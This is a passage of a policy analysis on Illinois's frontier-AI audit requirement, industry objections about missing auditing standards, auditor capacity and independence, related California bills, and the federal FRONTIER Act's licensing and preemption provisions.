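### The objection that there are no standards

TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, opposed the audit requirement. According to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, its representative, Ninia Linero, told a Senate committee that Illinois would be requiring private actors to make "highly subjective determinations" without established national standards, certifications or clear regulatory guardrails. John Curran, the Republican leader in the state Senate, had made a similar point about an earlier draft, saying that nothing would stop his next-door neighbour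 from being an auditor, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. Amendments then added competence requirements, and Curran later became a co-sponsor.

NetChoice, another trade association, made the objection at greater length. In *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) argued that the bill relied on "generally accepted auditing standards" that do not exist for frontier AI. She also objected to a ban on models that pose an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk, and asked whether a 0.1 per cent chance was reasonable. The Act's safety provisions contain no such ban, so this objection does not apply. Her objection to "meaningful human oversight" is stronger, because the Act uses the phrase in its definition of catastrophic risk without explaining it.

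The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, answered that small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms could do the work. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, adds that companies and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law itself may prompt them to develop methods. The report also argues that the audit is modest, because it checks whether a developer follows its own framework and not whether its safeguards are good enough.

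The audit's modest scope answers much of the objection, because an auditor does not need a national standard for AI safety to find out whether a company ran the tests it promised. But this argument is convincing only when the promises are specific, as the NYU centre acknowledges. Its example is a framework saying that the company "may also solicit external expert input", which nobody could audit meaningfully. TechNet's objection is therefore partly about documents that the industry writes itself, and a company that fears subjective judgements can reduce them by writing more precisely.

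A developer could also make its framework so vague that no auditor could find a breach. The Act does little to prevent this, since it requires a framework to cover the ten subjects but sets no minimum level of detail. Accountants might do more, because the IAASB's rules normally bar them from giving assurance against vague criteria, and American accountants follow similar rules. Illinois requires the developer to find an auditor, but no firm has to take the job. If the big firms refused to audit vague frameworks, developers would have to make the wording more precise or hire a less demanding auditor.

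It is also unclear whether enough suitable auditors exist. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, point out that the law creates no licence, registry or disciplinary board for auditors. Accounting firms know how to check a company against written controls and can hire technical experts, but they have yet to build that expertise into an auditing method that meets professional standards. Specialist evaluators already have the expertise but often have research ties to the developers. The Malackowskis founded a company that sells AI assurance and would benefit from a new profession, but their description fits what METR's work has shown. Someone will have to decide, for example, whether METR's free use of the companies' models counts as a financial interest.

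Two California bills from 2025 addressed the shortage. AB 1405 proposed requiring AI auditors to enrol in a state register and giving the public a way to report misconduct. A register helps buyers find auditors and helps the state remove bad ones, but it does not specify what auditors should measure. SB 813 proposed that the state designate private organisations to certify AI developers, each under its own approved plan. As introduced, it would also have given certified developers a defence against lawsuits over injuries or damage caused by their models. This would have given developers a strong incentive to seek certification, but an equally strong one to choose the most lenient certifier. Human Rights Watch's warning about letting companies use social audits as a legal defence applies here too.

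### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026, would go further than Illinois. According to BillTrack50, licensed "independent verification organizations" would continually assess the largest developers. They would judge whether a framework adequately limits catastrophic risk, which the Illinois auditor does not have to do. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

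Licensing would address the complaint that anyone can call himself an auditor. But judging adequacy is harder than judging compliance, so TechNet's worry about subjective decisions would apply more strongly. The licensed organisations would need to agree on how much risk is acceptable, which AI developers have mostly failed to define for themselves.

The bill is far from becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced. The main argument since then has been about state laws. The original text would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. It might have displaced Illinois's audits, depending on whether "new" covers an existing law.

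Trahan released an outline on 19 November that would let stricter state laws survive, but the full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Under this approach, someone would have to decide whether a given state law is stricter than the federal one. At a debate on 1 December, the head of a technology trade group called for one national standard, and a Utah legislator objected to a three-year limit on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

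The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed lapses. Unless it passes the FRONTIER Act in the next few weeks, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in a House that Democrats control.
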